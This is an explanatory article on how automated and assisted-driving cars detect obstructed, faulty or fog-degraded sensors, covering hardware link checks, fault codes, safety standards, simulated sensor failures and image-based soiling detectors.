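# How automated cars detect blocked and faulty sensors

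## What can go wrong with a car's sensors?

Automated cars use cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors to locate the road and everything on it, and all four can lose performance during a drive. Frost, snow, mud or condensation can cover a sensor, a connector can work loose, and fog can obscure the road even when a sensor is working properly. Engineers call any such loss of performance degradation. A car that detects degradation can warn the driver, clean the sensor, switch off the functions that depend on it, or stop. Degradation affects both driver assistance systems, which a human must supervise at all times, and driverless cars, where nobody is expected to take over.

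### How the four sensors work

A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto a grid of pixels. Each pixel records how much light reached it during the exposure, and a processor turns the readings into a colour picture. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) classes the camera as a passive sensor because it emits nothing. A single camera therefore does not measure distance, and software has to infer it from cues such as an object's apparent size. The main forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen near the rear-view mirror, with others in the side mirrors or door pillars, the bumper and the tailgate. The wipers keep the outside of the windscreen clear, but the inside can mist over. Exposed lenses collect spray, salt, mud and frost, which engineers call soiling. The hardware also wears out. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*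 (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what degrades a car's outward-looking sensors, lists cracked lenses, dead pixels and electrical overloads.

Radar sends out radio waves, mostly between 76 and 81 GHz, and analyses the echoes. A typical car radar transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo arrives, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. A moving object also shifts the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), which gives its speed towards or away from the car. The radar can separate two objects by distance only if their distances differ by at least about c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency sweep. A 1 GHz sweep gives 15 cm. The radar measures direction much more coarsely, by comparing the echo across several antennas.

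Carmakers can hide radar behind a bumper or a brand emblem because radio waves pass through plastic, and *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that some units fit inside a side mirror. Water, ice and dirt on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, weaken the signal both as it leaves and as it returns. A minor knock to the bumper can leave the radar pointing a degree or two off its axis, even when the radome is clean.

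Lidar works roughly like radar but uses infrared laser light instead of radio waves. Most commonly, the sensor fires a pulse and times the reflection. The distance is R = cτ/2, where τ is the round-trip time, so an echo that returns after one microsecond comes from 150 m away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces around the car. Lidar units are generally bigger than radars and need a clear window, so they tend to sit on the roof, above the windscreen or in the grille. Droplets, ice and mud on that window block part of the light and reflect some of it straight back, which Iqbal and colleagues describe as a source of false returns close to the sensor. The laser also dims with age, and the scanning mechanism in rotating models wears.

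Ultrasonic sensors are the coin-sized discs in a car's bumper, used for parking, blind-spot detection and avoiding nearby obstacles. Each has a small membrane that vibrates to send a pulse too high for humans to hear, then picks up the echo. The sensor times the echo to measure distance. Sound travels about 340 m in a second, so an echo from an object one metre away takes about six milliseconds to return. The membrane keeps vibrating briefly after each pulse, and this ring-down masks echoes from objects that are almost touching the car. The sensor's range is only a few metres. Snow, ice and mud can pack directly onto the membrane, and the discs are also exposed to scrapes because they sit at bumper height.

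*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensing methods, rates radar "very good" in adverse weather, ultrasonic sensors moderate, and cameras and lidar poor. For durability, it ranks radar first and ultrasonic sensors last. The weather ratings cover only rain, fog, snow and dust in the air. A radar that works well in a blizzard can still stop detecting objects if wet snow covers the emblem in front of it.

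### Obstruction, fault and reduced visibility

An obstruction is material on or directly in front of a sensor that distorts or blocks what it receives, such as frost on a reversing camera. The electronics behind it still work normally. A fault is a malfunction of the sensor itself or of its wiring, power supply or software, such as a disconnected camera. Reduced visibility occurs when conditions such as fog or low sun mean that the light reaching a clean, working camera carries too little information about the road.

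Severe fog can make a working sensor appear broken. To simulate fog for lidar, Possenti and colleagues multiply the light returning from an object at distance r by exp(−2σr), where σ measures how thick the fog is and visibility is 3.912/σ. At a visibility of 100 m, an object 50 m away returns about 2% of the light it would in clear air. They use the formula to grade the severity of simulated fog, not to predict how far a lidar can detect objects, but it gives an idea of how quickly fog weakens the signal.

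The remedy depends on the cause. A heater, a washer or a person with a cloth can remove an obstruction, but a loose connector has to be repaired in a workshop. In fog, the car should slow down or not drive in automated mode until the fog lifts. A car that misjudges the cause may run its washers needlessly in fog, or send its owner to a garage because of frost that would soon have melted.

Telling the causes apart is hard because software mostly works from the symptom. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of 65 studies of sensing for automated vehicles, Viktor (2026) lists possible reasons for a camera's software to report low confidence: an ambiguous scene, heavy rain, a dirty lens, overexposure, damaged optics or a failed image processor. A lidar that returns few points may have a partly blocked window or failing hardware, or it may be pointing at something dark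 or far away, or through rain. Viktor adds that most public driving datasets record difficult surroundings but don't label the sensor's health. A network trained on them can therefore learn to detect a problem without learning to identify its cause.

A disconnected camera is easier to detect because it delivers no picture, and Viktor expects a fully blocked one to be relatively easy to detect too. Partial blockages and problems that develop slowly are harder. Several causes can also act at once, as when low sun, a wet road and spray from the lorry ahead all affect the same lens. The car doesn't always need to know the cause. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) uses radar, lidar and camera recordings from a test vehicle in controlled rain and fog, by day and by night, to develop a method that finds the affected parts of the data and estimates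 how degraded they are. Later software can then give those parts less weight, but it would also need to know the cause to choose between turning on a lens heater and slowing down.

### Five origins and two safety standards

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor problems into five categories by root cause. They call all of them "faults", including mud and fog, though in strict engineering usage a fault is a malfunction.

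| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Dimming laser, worn scanner | Weakened receiver amplifier, failed antenna element |
| Environmental | Glare, fog, condensation on the lens | Fog, snow, mud or ice on the window | Deposits on the radome, stray reflections that create ghost objects |
| Calibration | Drifting focus, shifted mounting | Distance errors, shifted mounting | Antenna pointing off its axis |
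| Software | Dropped frames, failed colour processing | Lost data packets, crashed driver software | Object lists that arrive late |
| Combined ("synergistic") | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | Unbalanced scanner in fog | Heat-warped housing among reflective surroundings |

The environmental row groups obstruction with reduced visibility. That is reasonable in a scheme organized by root cause, since snow in the air and snow on the lens have the same origin, but the two problems need different remedies.

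Even a small calibration error can make a car misjudge where objects are. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that a camera that has rotated by one degree relative to the lidar misplaces an object 100 m away by 1.75 m, about half the width of a traffic lane. The image stays sharp, so a detector that checks only for blur or missing data will miss the error.

The evidence behind the table is uneven. Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar hardware. They built the combined category by pairing entries from the other four, so its examples are plausible mechanisms rather than recorded field failures. They also leave out ultrasonic sensors because they consider cameras, lidar and radar the main sensors for safety-critical three-dimensional perception. An older review, *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* by Matos and colleagues (2024), covers ultrasonic sensors.

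The origin of a problem also determines which safety standard applies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It applies to faults such as a dead pixel array or crashed firmware, and Possenti and colleagues assign the hardware, calibration and software categories mainly to it.

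ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the system has malfunctioned. ISO (2022) calls a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's restricted range, a performance insufficiency, and calls the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. A camera's inability to see through frost is a performance insufficiency, and the frost is the triggering condition. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. Environmental problems therefore fall under ISO 21448, while a combined case, such as the cracked lens with condensation inside it, involves both standards. Possenti and colleagues describe this mapping as indicative, and say that a sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age could come under either standard. ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

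A camera can pass every electrical self-test and still be useless under a layer of ice, so carmakers have to check its view separately from its wiring.

### Who has to respond

When a sensor fails or ices over, a person or a system must take over the driving or stop the car. ISO 21448 calls this the fallback and gives "a sensor blocked by ice" as an example of an event that requires one. Who or what performs the fallback depends on the car's level of automation, which the engineering association SAE defines on a scale from 0 to 5 in its document J3016.

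At Levels 0 to 2, the driver is responsible for making up for a failed sensor. Level 0 includes warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking, Level 1 steers or controls speed, and Level 2 does both. According to SAE's chart, reproduced in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), drivers are driving whenever these features are on and must supervise them constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Under these definitions, a Level 2 car doesn't have to detect frost on its own camera, because the driver is expected to compensate. But the driver may not know that the camera is blocked. The windscreen can be clear while a camera in the bumper is caked in salt, and the driver's first sign of trouble may be the car drifting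 out of its lane.

At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and a person has to be ready to take over on request. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons Wavelength, the automated system must determine whether a failure affects its driving and ask the person to intervene in good time. Detecting failures matters far more here than at lower levels, because the person is allowed to look away from the road and will not act until asked.

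At Level 4, nobody in the car is responsible for noticing a sensor problem that the system misses, such as ice on the lidar. The system must handle its own degradation within its set conditions, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system would do the same on any road that a human could drive.

### Four outcomes, and the problem of lateness

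A detector of degradation can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The detector reports degradation | The detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The sensor is degraded** | Correct alarm | Missed detection |
| **The sensor works well enough** | False alarm | Correct silence |

If a car fails to detect a blocked or faulty sensor, it keeps driving on bad data. A false alarm can switch off emergency braking that was working, stop a driverless car in traffic, or leave a fault code (an identifier for a failed test) that sends a mechanic looking for a fault that doesn't exist. False alarms also lead drivers to ignore later warnings.

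False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the detector is good, because sensors work properly most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera is degraded in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and that its detector catches 95 of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 9,900. That gives 198 minutes of false alarms and 95 of correct ones, so about two warnings in three are wrong. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real degradation.

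The table leaves out timing, but a correct alarm can come too late. At 30 m/s, an ordinary motorway speed, a car covers 60 m in two seconds. If the warning appears only one second before the driver needs to brake, the detector has correctly found the fault, but the driver is no better off than with no warning. It therefore makes sense to count a late alarm as a missed detection. Whether the warning came in time is also a central question in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility.

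Some delay in detection is unavoidable, because a splash of dirty water can clear within a second while frost may stay for the whole journey. Waiting longer to tell them apart reduces false alarms but delays warnings. Possenti and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the detection rate and the delay for each type of problem, and have released software with 94 routines that add artificial defects to recorded sensor data for such tests. They have not calibrated the software's severity levels against real degraded sensors, so a detector that scores well on simulated mud would still need to be tested with real mud.

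## How does a car notice a disconnected or broken sensor?

A car can detect a disconnected sensor by checking the electricity and data that pass between the sensor and the computer. These checks don't depend on the road scene, so darkness and fog don't affect them. They are much worse at detecting a sensor that keeps sending correctly formatted but wrong data.

### Power and the camera link

Many cars power a camera through the same coaxial cable that carries its pictures, so the computer can measure the current the camera draws. A disconnected camera draws almost none, while a crushed cable whose conductors touch draws far too much. *DS90UH929-Q1* (2014), Texas Instruments' datasheet for a chip with a link of the kind used in car cameras, lists the wiring problems the chip can detect: a broken cable, shorts to ground or to the battery, and wires connected the wrong way round. All of them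 produce the same "cable not detected" signal, so a mechanic still has to find out which problem it is.

The camera can also monitor itself. Texas Instruments makes a camera-side chip that senses voltage and temperature and has a built-in self-test. Secci and Ceccarelli's *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports that heat can distort the picture or stop it altogether. A temperature reading that climbs too high can therefore give a warning before the picture fails. Texas Instruments' *DS90UB960-Q1* (2016) describes a hub chip that receives four bytes of status from the camera's end of the cable and can alert the processor when any bit in the first byte changes.

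The picture travels as a fast stream of bits. A chip in the camera, the serializer, packs the video together with control messages and timing information, and a deserializer at the computer unpacks it. The deserializer must synchronise with the incoming signal, and it reports "lock" once the signal is stable. If someone pulls out the connector, the deserializer loses lock. The receiver in Texas Instruments' *DS90UB638-Q1* (2023) can also use bit errors to determine whether it still has lock, and the system can forward video only while lock holds.

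Lock shows that the two chips are synchronised, but the link can stay locked and carry no video if the image sensor crashes. Analog Devices' *No Video?*, a guide to a competing link called GMSL, therefore uses separate signals to check that pixels are entering the serializer and that video is passing through the deserializer. If the link is locked but no pixels are entering the serializer, the cable is probably sound and the problem is in the camera or its settings.

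Other tests detect damaged images. The deserializer in Texas Instruments' *DS90UB962-Q1* (2018) counts the lines in every frame and can alert the processor if the number changes. The DS90UB960-Q1 checks parity, a simple test that detects a single flipped bit. The system designer chooses how many parity errors raise a flag, so the system can ignore a brief burst of interference but still flag a corroding connector. By default, the error count resets to zero when the link loses lock, so software that reads it too rarely could miss the errors that came just before a disconnection.

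A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is stronger than parity. The sender calculates a short number from the data and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Randomly scrambled data passes an n-bit check about once in 2ⁿ times, or once in 65,536 for 16 bits. The *MAX96752*, a GMSL chip for displays, protects control messages with a 16-bit check, resends them after an error, and offers an optional 32-bit check on each line of video. The processor at the end of the chain can also run its own tests. Qualcomm's *QCS6490 CSI IRQ STATUS Register Description* (2025), which covers a general-purpose processor rather than a car computer, lists error flags for a frame that starts but never ends and for a data packet shorter than the length given in its header.

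Built-in test patterns help locate a fault. The DS90UB960-Q1 hub can generate a known image in place of the camera's picture. If the image reaches the processor intact, the path from the hub to the processor works, but this doesn't test the camera or its cable.

These datasheets describe what a chip can detect. The carmaker decides which tests to switch on and what the car does when one fails.

### Three missing frames

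If a camera sends 30 frames a second and the computer declares a fault after three missing frames, detection takes 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in that time, before it issues a warning or begins to brake.

If the computer waited for ten missing frames before reporting a fault, the car would travel 10 metres in the third of a second that took. Reacting to a single missing frame would cut the distance to about a metre, but any brief interruption would then raise a false alarm. Loss of lock can reveal a fault sooner, because the receiver can report it without waiting for the next frame.

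A frame can be sharp and complete but still arrive late. At 108 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds means the frame shows the road from 3 metres further back. Frame counters reveal missing or repeated frames, and timestamps reveal late ones. The contents list of the Texas Instruments hub's datasheet includes a function that uses timestamps to detect when video streams have drifted out of sync.

### Messages on the vehicle network

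Many radars process their own signals and send the computer a list of objects over a shared network such as CAN (Controller Area Network). Each message should arrive at a known interval, so the computer can declare a timeout when one doesn't arrive on time. Messages can also arrive corrupted, repeated or out of order.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software specifications, defines protections for such messages. Those listed in its *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) include a counter, an identifier, a length, a CRC and a timeout. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) explains that two of the protection profiles are meant for messages between a car's control units on CAN and FlexRay, another vehicle network.

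To protect each message it sends, a radar raises the counter by one, adds the identifier and calculates the CRC. The receiving computer recalculates the CRC to detect corruption and compares the counter with the last one it received. An unchanged counter means a repeated message, and a jump of more than one means that at least one message went missing. The computer uses the identifier to detect a message that reached the wrong recipient. *autosar-e2e*, an open-source implementation, pairs these checks with the same errors.

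These checks establish that the message arrived as the radar sent it. If the radar miscalculates a lorry's position, the CRC will still be correct because it is calculated from the message containing that error.

### Sensors that send plausible but wrong data

A dead sensor is easy to catch because the computer can check whether each frame or message arrives when it is due. A camera stuck on one picture is harder to catch because it may still draw normal current, keep its link locked and send the right number of lines with valid checksums. To find this fault, the software has to check whether the content changes as it should.

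**Frozen images.** The simplest test compares each frame with the one before it. One measure is the average change in brightness,

D = (1/N) Σ |Yₜ(i) − Yₜ₋₁(i)|,

where Yₜ(i) is the brightness of pixel i in frame t and N is the number of pixels. If the wheels are turning and D stays near zero, the picture has probably frozen. *A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014), which concerns video in general, recommends a threshold slightly above zero rather than exactly zero. The freeze detector it used had trouble with two videos that contained mostly slow, smooth motion. A car on an empty, unlit road could pose the same difficulty, so it makes sense to require several near-identical frames while the car is clearly moving. A frame counter helps only if the image sensor itself writes the number into each picture. If a chip further along adds the number,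 a frozen picture can carry a fresh one.

**Repeated lidar scans.** If a car drives towards a wall at 30 metres a second and its lidar scans ten times a second, each scan should show the wall 3 metres closer. If the distance doesn't change, the lidar or its software is probably resending an old scan. Even in a parked car, a working lidar's measurements vary slightly from scan to scan, so identical scans suggest the same fault.

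**Stuck pixels.** Secci and Ceccarelli classify dead pixels and banding (parallel lines across the picture) as failures that alter the image rather than remove it. Software can detect a stuck pixel by following each pixel over many frames as the car drives through changing light, because a stuck pixel stays dark or bright while healthy ones vary with the scene. A few stuck pixels may do no harm, so the test also needs limits on how many are acceptable and how close together they can be.

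When a lidar's laser weakens, the sensor still detects nearby objects normally but misses distant ones. For a surface larger than the beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so maximum range is roughly proportional to the square root of laser power. A lidar that normally detects such a surface up to 200 metres away would reach only about 179 metres after losing 20% of its laser power. A small light detector inside the housing can detect the power loss by measuring each outgoing pulse before it reaches the window.

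According to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a study of attacks on lidar, manufacturers typically build in self-checks that run at start-up and periodically afterwards. A minor fault puts the unit into a warning state, while a serious one typically makes it cut its power or communication. Too much laser power could injure someone's eyes, as could a stalled motor that holds the beam on one spot. Manufacturers define their own fault lists, so one lidar may shut down over a problem that another only reports.

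A lidar that has been knocked out of alignment can still produce a detailed point cloud, but the cloud is rotated relative to the car, which can make a distant vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane. *FlowCalib* (2026) detects such errors from the apparent motion of the scene. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight backwards relative to it. If the lidar has turned sideways by one degree, they also appear to drift sideways by about 1.7 centimetres for every metre the car travels. *FlowCalib* can also report which axis is affected.

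Other methods compare the lidar with a camera or radar, but a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one has moved. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) checks only whether a lidar and camera are still aligned, which takes less computing than calculating the size of the misalignment. *RLCNet* (2025) estimates that size, and its monitoring system detects shifts as small as 0.08 degrees and 1.6 centimetres from two consecutive frames.

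Correcting the alignment automatically is riskier because a bad correction can make a small error worse. In *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), a method that matched edges between lidar and camera failed under mild simulated drift when it used a single frame. Using several frames revealed severe rotation but still gave no safe rule for when to apply a correction. Using such a method to request a workshop check would be safer than letting it realign the sensors during a drive.

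### When a simulated lidar goes silent

Even the easiest fault to detect is dangerous if the driving software doesn't respond to it. In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), Matos and colleagues tested this by connecting Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, to the CARLA driving simulator. They sent a van along an urban route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and an intersection without traffic lights.

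They interfered with the lidar, the satellite positioning and three outputs of the inertial unit, which measures the car's rotation, acceleration and orientation. In a "silent" failure, the data stopped. In a "severe noise" failure, random errors far exceeded the sensor's normal inaccuracy. For lidar, these errors shifted points by 2% to 10% of their distance. Each failure began at one of five places on the route and lasted until the end of the run, which gave 50 runs. Another 25 runs with only normal noise all finished without incident.

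| Affected data | Data stopped | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Rotation (gyroscope) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| Acceleration | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | 5 completed | 5 completed |

A timeout means the van failed to finish within three minutes but did not crash or leave its lane. The van stopped every time when the lidar noise was severe, but with no lidar data at all, it kept driving until it hit another vehicle or a pedestrian.

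The van depended on lidar to detect obstacles and to find its position by matching the lidar data to a map. Satellite positioning therefore mattered little, though the researchers warn that this might not be true on an open motorway. The gyroscope results show that wrong data can be worse than none. When the gyroscope stopped sending data, the software kept working with corrections from the lidar, but noisy readings made it register turns the van hadn't made. The researchers repeated the noisy gyroscope test 25 more times, and the van crashed in 14 of those runs and completed none.

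The experiment doesn't show whether Autoware failed to detect the missing lidar data or detected it and failed to stop. A timeout like the one in the three-frame example could have triggered a stop within a few metres. The results come from a single software configuration in simulation, without a working camera, so they are weak evidence of how often a production car would crash. They do show that a car's response to a sensor that stops sending data needs its own test.

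### From a failed test to a stored fault code

Cars typically count failures before they register a fault, because one missing frame rarely justifies a visit to a garage. UDS documentation's *Diagnostic Trouble Code (DTC)*, a guide to a diagnostic protocol that workshop tools use, describes a counter that runs from −128 to 127. Each failed test raises the counter and each passed test lowers it, by amounts the manufacturer chooses. The computer marks the test as failed when the counter reaches 127 and as passed when it reaches −128.

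The counter reproduces the three-frame rule if each missing frame adds 85 and each good frame subtracts 1. During normal driving it sits at −128, and three missing frames in a row take it to 127. A loose connector that drops one frame every second would never trigger a rule that required three in a row, but the counter would reach 127 on the fifth lost frame, four seconds after the first. After the connection recovered, the counter would need 255 good frames, or 8.5 seconds, to return to −128. The counter restarts at zero at the beginning of each operation cycle, such as when the driver switches on the ignition, so just after start-up two missing frames would be enough to reach 127.

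The computer keeps a status for each fault code. "Pending" means the test has failed during the current or previous operation cycle, and "confirmed" marks the code for long-term storage. In the UDS guide, a code becomes confirmed as soon as its test is marked failed. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Diagnostic Event Manager* (2024) bases confirmation on operation cycles, so a manufacturer can wait until the fault returns on a later drive. The status also records whether the test has run. For example, a frozen-image test that needs a moving car can't pass or fail while the car is parked.

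AUTOSAR distinguishes a "fault", which concerns the component itself and may need a repair, from an "occurrence", which can result from conditions the control unit can't influence. If the car can tell them apart, a disconnected camera is a fault and a frosted camera is an occurrence. The specification also lets engineers record which components depend on others. If a shared network fails, the software can mark every sensor on it as failed and filter out the entries this causes, so the mechanic doesn't have to investigate each sensor separately.

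Codes vary by manufacturer, but a confirmed code is commonly cleared in one of two ways, according to UDS documentation. A mechanic can send a clear command from a diagnostic tool, or the code can expire after enough operation cycles without the fault. The usual threshold is 40 cycles, or about four weeks for someone who drives to work and back five days a week. A code from an intermittent fault can therefore remain long after the warning has gone out. A sensor can also be faulty when a diagnostic tool shows no codes, because AUTOSAR allows manufacturers to hide a code from these tools while the car continues to process it. If a mechanic clears the code without fixing the connector, the counter will climb again the next time frames go missing.

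## How does a camera system recognise a dirty, frosted or fogged lens?

A camera covered in mud still draws normal current and delivers every frame on time, so software has to find the mud in the picture. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of cameras that watch railway crossings, snow and ice can block the whole view, while condensation blurs, shadows and distorts it. A water drop bends light like a small extra lens. In tests described in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a drop about 2 mm across made the picture behind it much less sharp.

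Engineers either write tests for known signs of dirt, such as blur, or train a neural network on pictures of dirty lenses. Hand-written tests need little data and computing power, and an engineer can see why one raised an alarm. Networks can also estimate how much is still visible through the dirt, but they often do badly with types of camera or deposit missing from their training data.

### Sharpness and contrast

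Dirt and condensation tend to remove fine detail, which software can measure by comparing neighbouring pixels. Suppose a bright line one pixel wide has a brightness of 200, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and the road around it 80. Brightness rises by 120 on one side of the line and falls by 120 on the other, a total change of 240. If a film on the lens spreads the line over six pixels, each is only 20 brighter than the road, and the total change drops to 40. The average difference between neighbouring pixels, called the gradient, is therefore a simple measure of sharpness.

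*A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation* (Bauer, 2023) describes a method that calculates brightness, local contrast, edge strength and three related quantities across a greyscale picture, then summarises them in 20 numbers. A support vector machine, a program that learns the boundary between groups of examples, uses these numbers to classify the picture as clean or soiled. It classified between 95.5% and 99.8% of the test pictures correctly in four datasets. The lowest score came from a version trained on only 531 pictures.

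Bauer also trained the program to tell soiling from blur, glare, noise and underexposure, which it did with 96.5% accuracy. This distinction helps a car choose a remedy, since a washer can remove mud but not glare. But all 1,606 pictures in this experiment came from one test vehicle, so the result may not hold for other cars.

### Dirt stays still while the scene moves

When a car is moving, the road and buildings shift across the picture, but a speck of mud stays on the same pixels. Einecke, Gandhi and Deigmoller (2014) used this to find raindrops, dirt and scratches in *Detection of camera artifacts from camera images*. Their software calculates how closely each pixel's values correlate between frames. The correlation is high for pixels behind dirt and low for those that show the passing scene. The calculation needs little enough computing power to run in the background on a driver assistance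 computer.

A patent published by the European Patent Office, *Static Soiling Detection and Correction* (2018), describes a similar method based on edges. The software marks places where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, then averages these marks over time. The edge of a passing tree might fall on a given pair of pixels for two frames out of 300, while the edge of a mud spot stays on the same pair in nearly all of them. The patent also describes estimating how much light each dirty pixel loses and brightening the pixel to compensate, which could work for a thin film but not for mud that lets no light through. A given car may use a different method.

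Both methods need the car to move, because everything in a parked car's picture stays still. They can't find overnight frost before the car sets off. Another filing at the European Patent Office describes a method for a stationary camera.

Some clean parts of the picture never change, even when the car is moving. For example, a wide-angle camera may see the car's own bumper, which the software has to ignore. The software can miss drops that slide across the lens because they don't stay on the same pixels, and an even film over the whole lens has no edges to detect.

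### When a clean lens looks covered

A smooth tunnel wall that fills the view has almost no edges, so a sharpness test can wrongly flag the lens as covered in mud. Darkness causes a similar problem because differences in brightness shrink as the light dims. If the exposure stays the same and the light falls to a tenth of its original level, a difference of 50 between two pixels becomes 5.

One remedy for darkness is to measure detail relative to local contrast. One of the quantities that Bauer uses is

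Î = (I − μ) / (σ + e),

where I is a pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the average brightness and the contrast of the small area around it, and e is a constant that prevents division by zero. Halving the light halves both I − μ and σ, so Î barely changes until noise takes over. This doesn't help with the tunnel wall, which has no detail to measure however bright it is.

Another remedy is to compare the picture with what the camera saw a moment ago. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built such a detector for surveillance cameras. It stores the average brightness and gradient of the last 12 frames that it accepted as clean. In their main test, it reported a covered lens when three things were true of a new frame:

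- The gradient was below 45% of the stored value.
- The average brightness had changed by more than 20 levels but no more than 45.
- The new average brightness was between 60 and 120.

Another check rejects pictures that seem to show only a change in lighting. The brightness limits prevent false alarms when someone switches off a light, but they also make the detector miss many real covers. For example, it would miss a cover that lowered the picture's brightness from 110 to 50.

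The detector caught 94% of covers in artificial clips made to suit these limits. It did far worse on UHCTD, a public set of surveillance videos with simulated tampering, where it caught 8 of all 192 covered lenses, or about 4%. It caught 6 of the 9 covers within its limits (67%), but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. It caught 6 of the 382 events outside its limits (1.6%), though many of these involved a moved or defocused camera.

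The detector raised no false alarms in nine hours of other surveillance footage. Ma and colleagues calculate from this that its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.33 an hour. At that limit, someone who drives an hour a day would still get a false alarm about every three days.

The most useful idea for cars is to keep frames that trigger an alarm out of the clean reference. When Ma and colleagues removed this rule, a lasting obstruction soon became part of the reference and the alarm stopped. The thresholds are less useful, because a surveillance camera films one scene, while a car can go from a detailed street to an empty snowfield within seconds.

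The method would miss slow-forming frost on either kind of camera. At 30 frames a second, 12 frames cover 0.4 seconds. If frost takes ten minutes to form, each frame looks almost the same as the previous 12, and the reference changes as the frost builds up.

If the lens is already frosted when the camera starts, the detector could use a frosted image as its reference. To prevent this, it treats very dark or flat frames at start-up as a sign that the lens is covered. This rule could cause a false alarm whenever the car starts in an unlit garage.

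### Teaching a network to recognise dirt

Engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo developed several of the best-known learned detectors. They designed these for surround-view cameras, which sit on the outside of the car and have very wide lenses for parking and low-speed driving. The first was *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019).

To train a network to detect dirt on a lens, researchers collected 76,448 pictures, and people drew rough outlines around the dirt. Software turned the outlines into labels for whole pictures or for tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and the network learned to predict these labels. The network's first part, the encoder, picks out patterns such as edges and textures. The car's object detector can use the same patterns, so detecting dirt requires adding only a small second part, the decoder.

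SoilingNet classified almost every whole picture correctly when the team trained and tested it on pictures from all four cameras. However, the results cover about 64,000 pictures, while the paper describes a test set of 15,291. The network may therefore have been trained on many of the pictures it was tested on, which makes the result less convincing.

A harder test used a network trained only on pictures from the front and rear cameras. It did well on those two, but with the side cameras included, it wrongly reported soiling in 30% of all clean pictures. Nearly all the errors must have come from the side cameras, where it would have misjudged about six in ten clean pictures. When Bauer repeated this test on a smaller set of pictures, the 20-number method was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for SoilingNet.

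SoilingNet was less reliable on tiles than on whole pictures. It found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but 29% to 41% of the tiles it reported as soiled were clean, depending on the camera.

SoilingNet had only two classes of soiling, transparent and opaque. Later work added semi-transparent. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, define the classes by what remains visible:

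| Class | What the camera can still see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Everything | No deposit |
| Transparent | Blurred objects or altered colours, but lines keep their shape | A little dust |
| Semi-transparent | Distorted lines or unrecognisable colours, but objects are still distinguishable | More dust, water drops |
| Opaque | Nothing behind the deposit | Mud, leaves |

The classes describe how clearly the scene is visible through the soiling, rather than what the soiling is made of, so water can belong to any of the three soiled classes. A large drop counts as opaque if it distorts the picture so much that nothing behind it is recognisable.

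### Counting dirty tiles

A detector needs to report where the dirt is as well as how much of the view it covers. For example, a picture of 1280 by 768 pixels divides into 240 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide, in 20 columns and 12 rows. If 30 tiles are opaque, the dirt covers 12.5% of the view. Those tiles could fill the top row and half of the next, where they might hide only sky, or form a block six tiles wide and five high in the middle, where they could hide a pedestrian or the car in front.

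*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier systems that washed the lens when most of the image tiles were not clear. Under that rule, 30 opaque tiles would not start the washer, wherever they were in the image.

*SoildNet* (Das, 2019) made tile classification small enough for a low-power car processor. In an ordinary network layer, every output channel uses every input channel. A layer with 32 channels in, 32 out and a 5 by 5 pixel filter needs 25 × 32 × 32 = 25,600 learned numbers, called weights. Splitting the channels into four groups cuts this to 6,400. Information can't pass between the groups, so SoildNet reorders the channels between layers to mix them. The final network has 87,601 weights and takes up 478 kilobytes, compared with 900,849 weights and 3,569 kilobytes for the original design.

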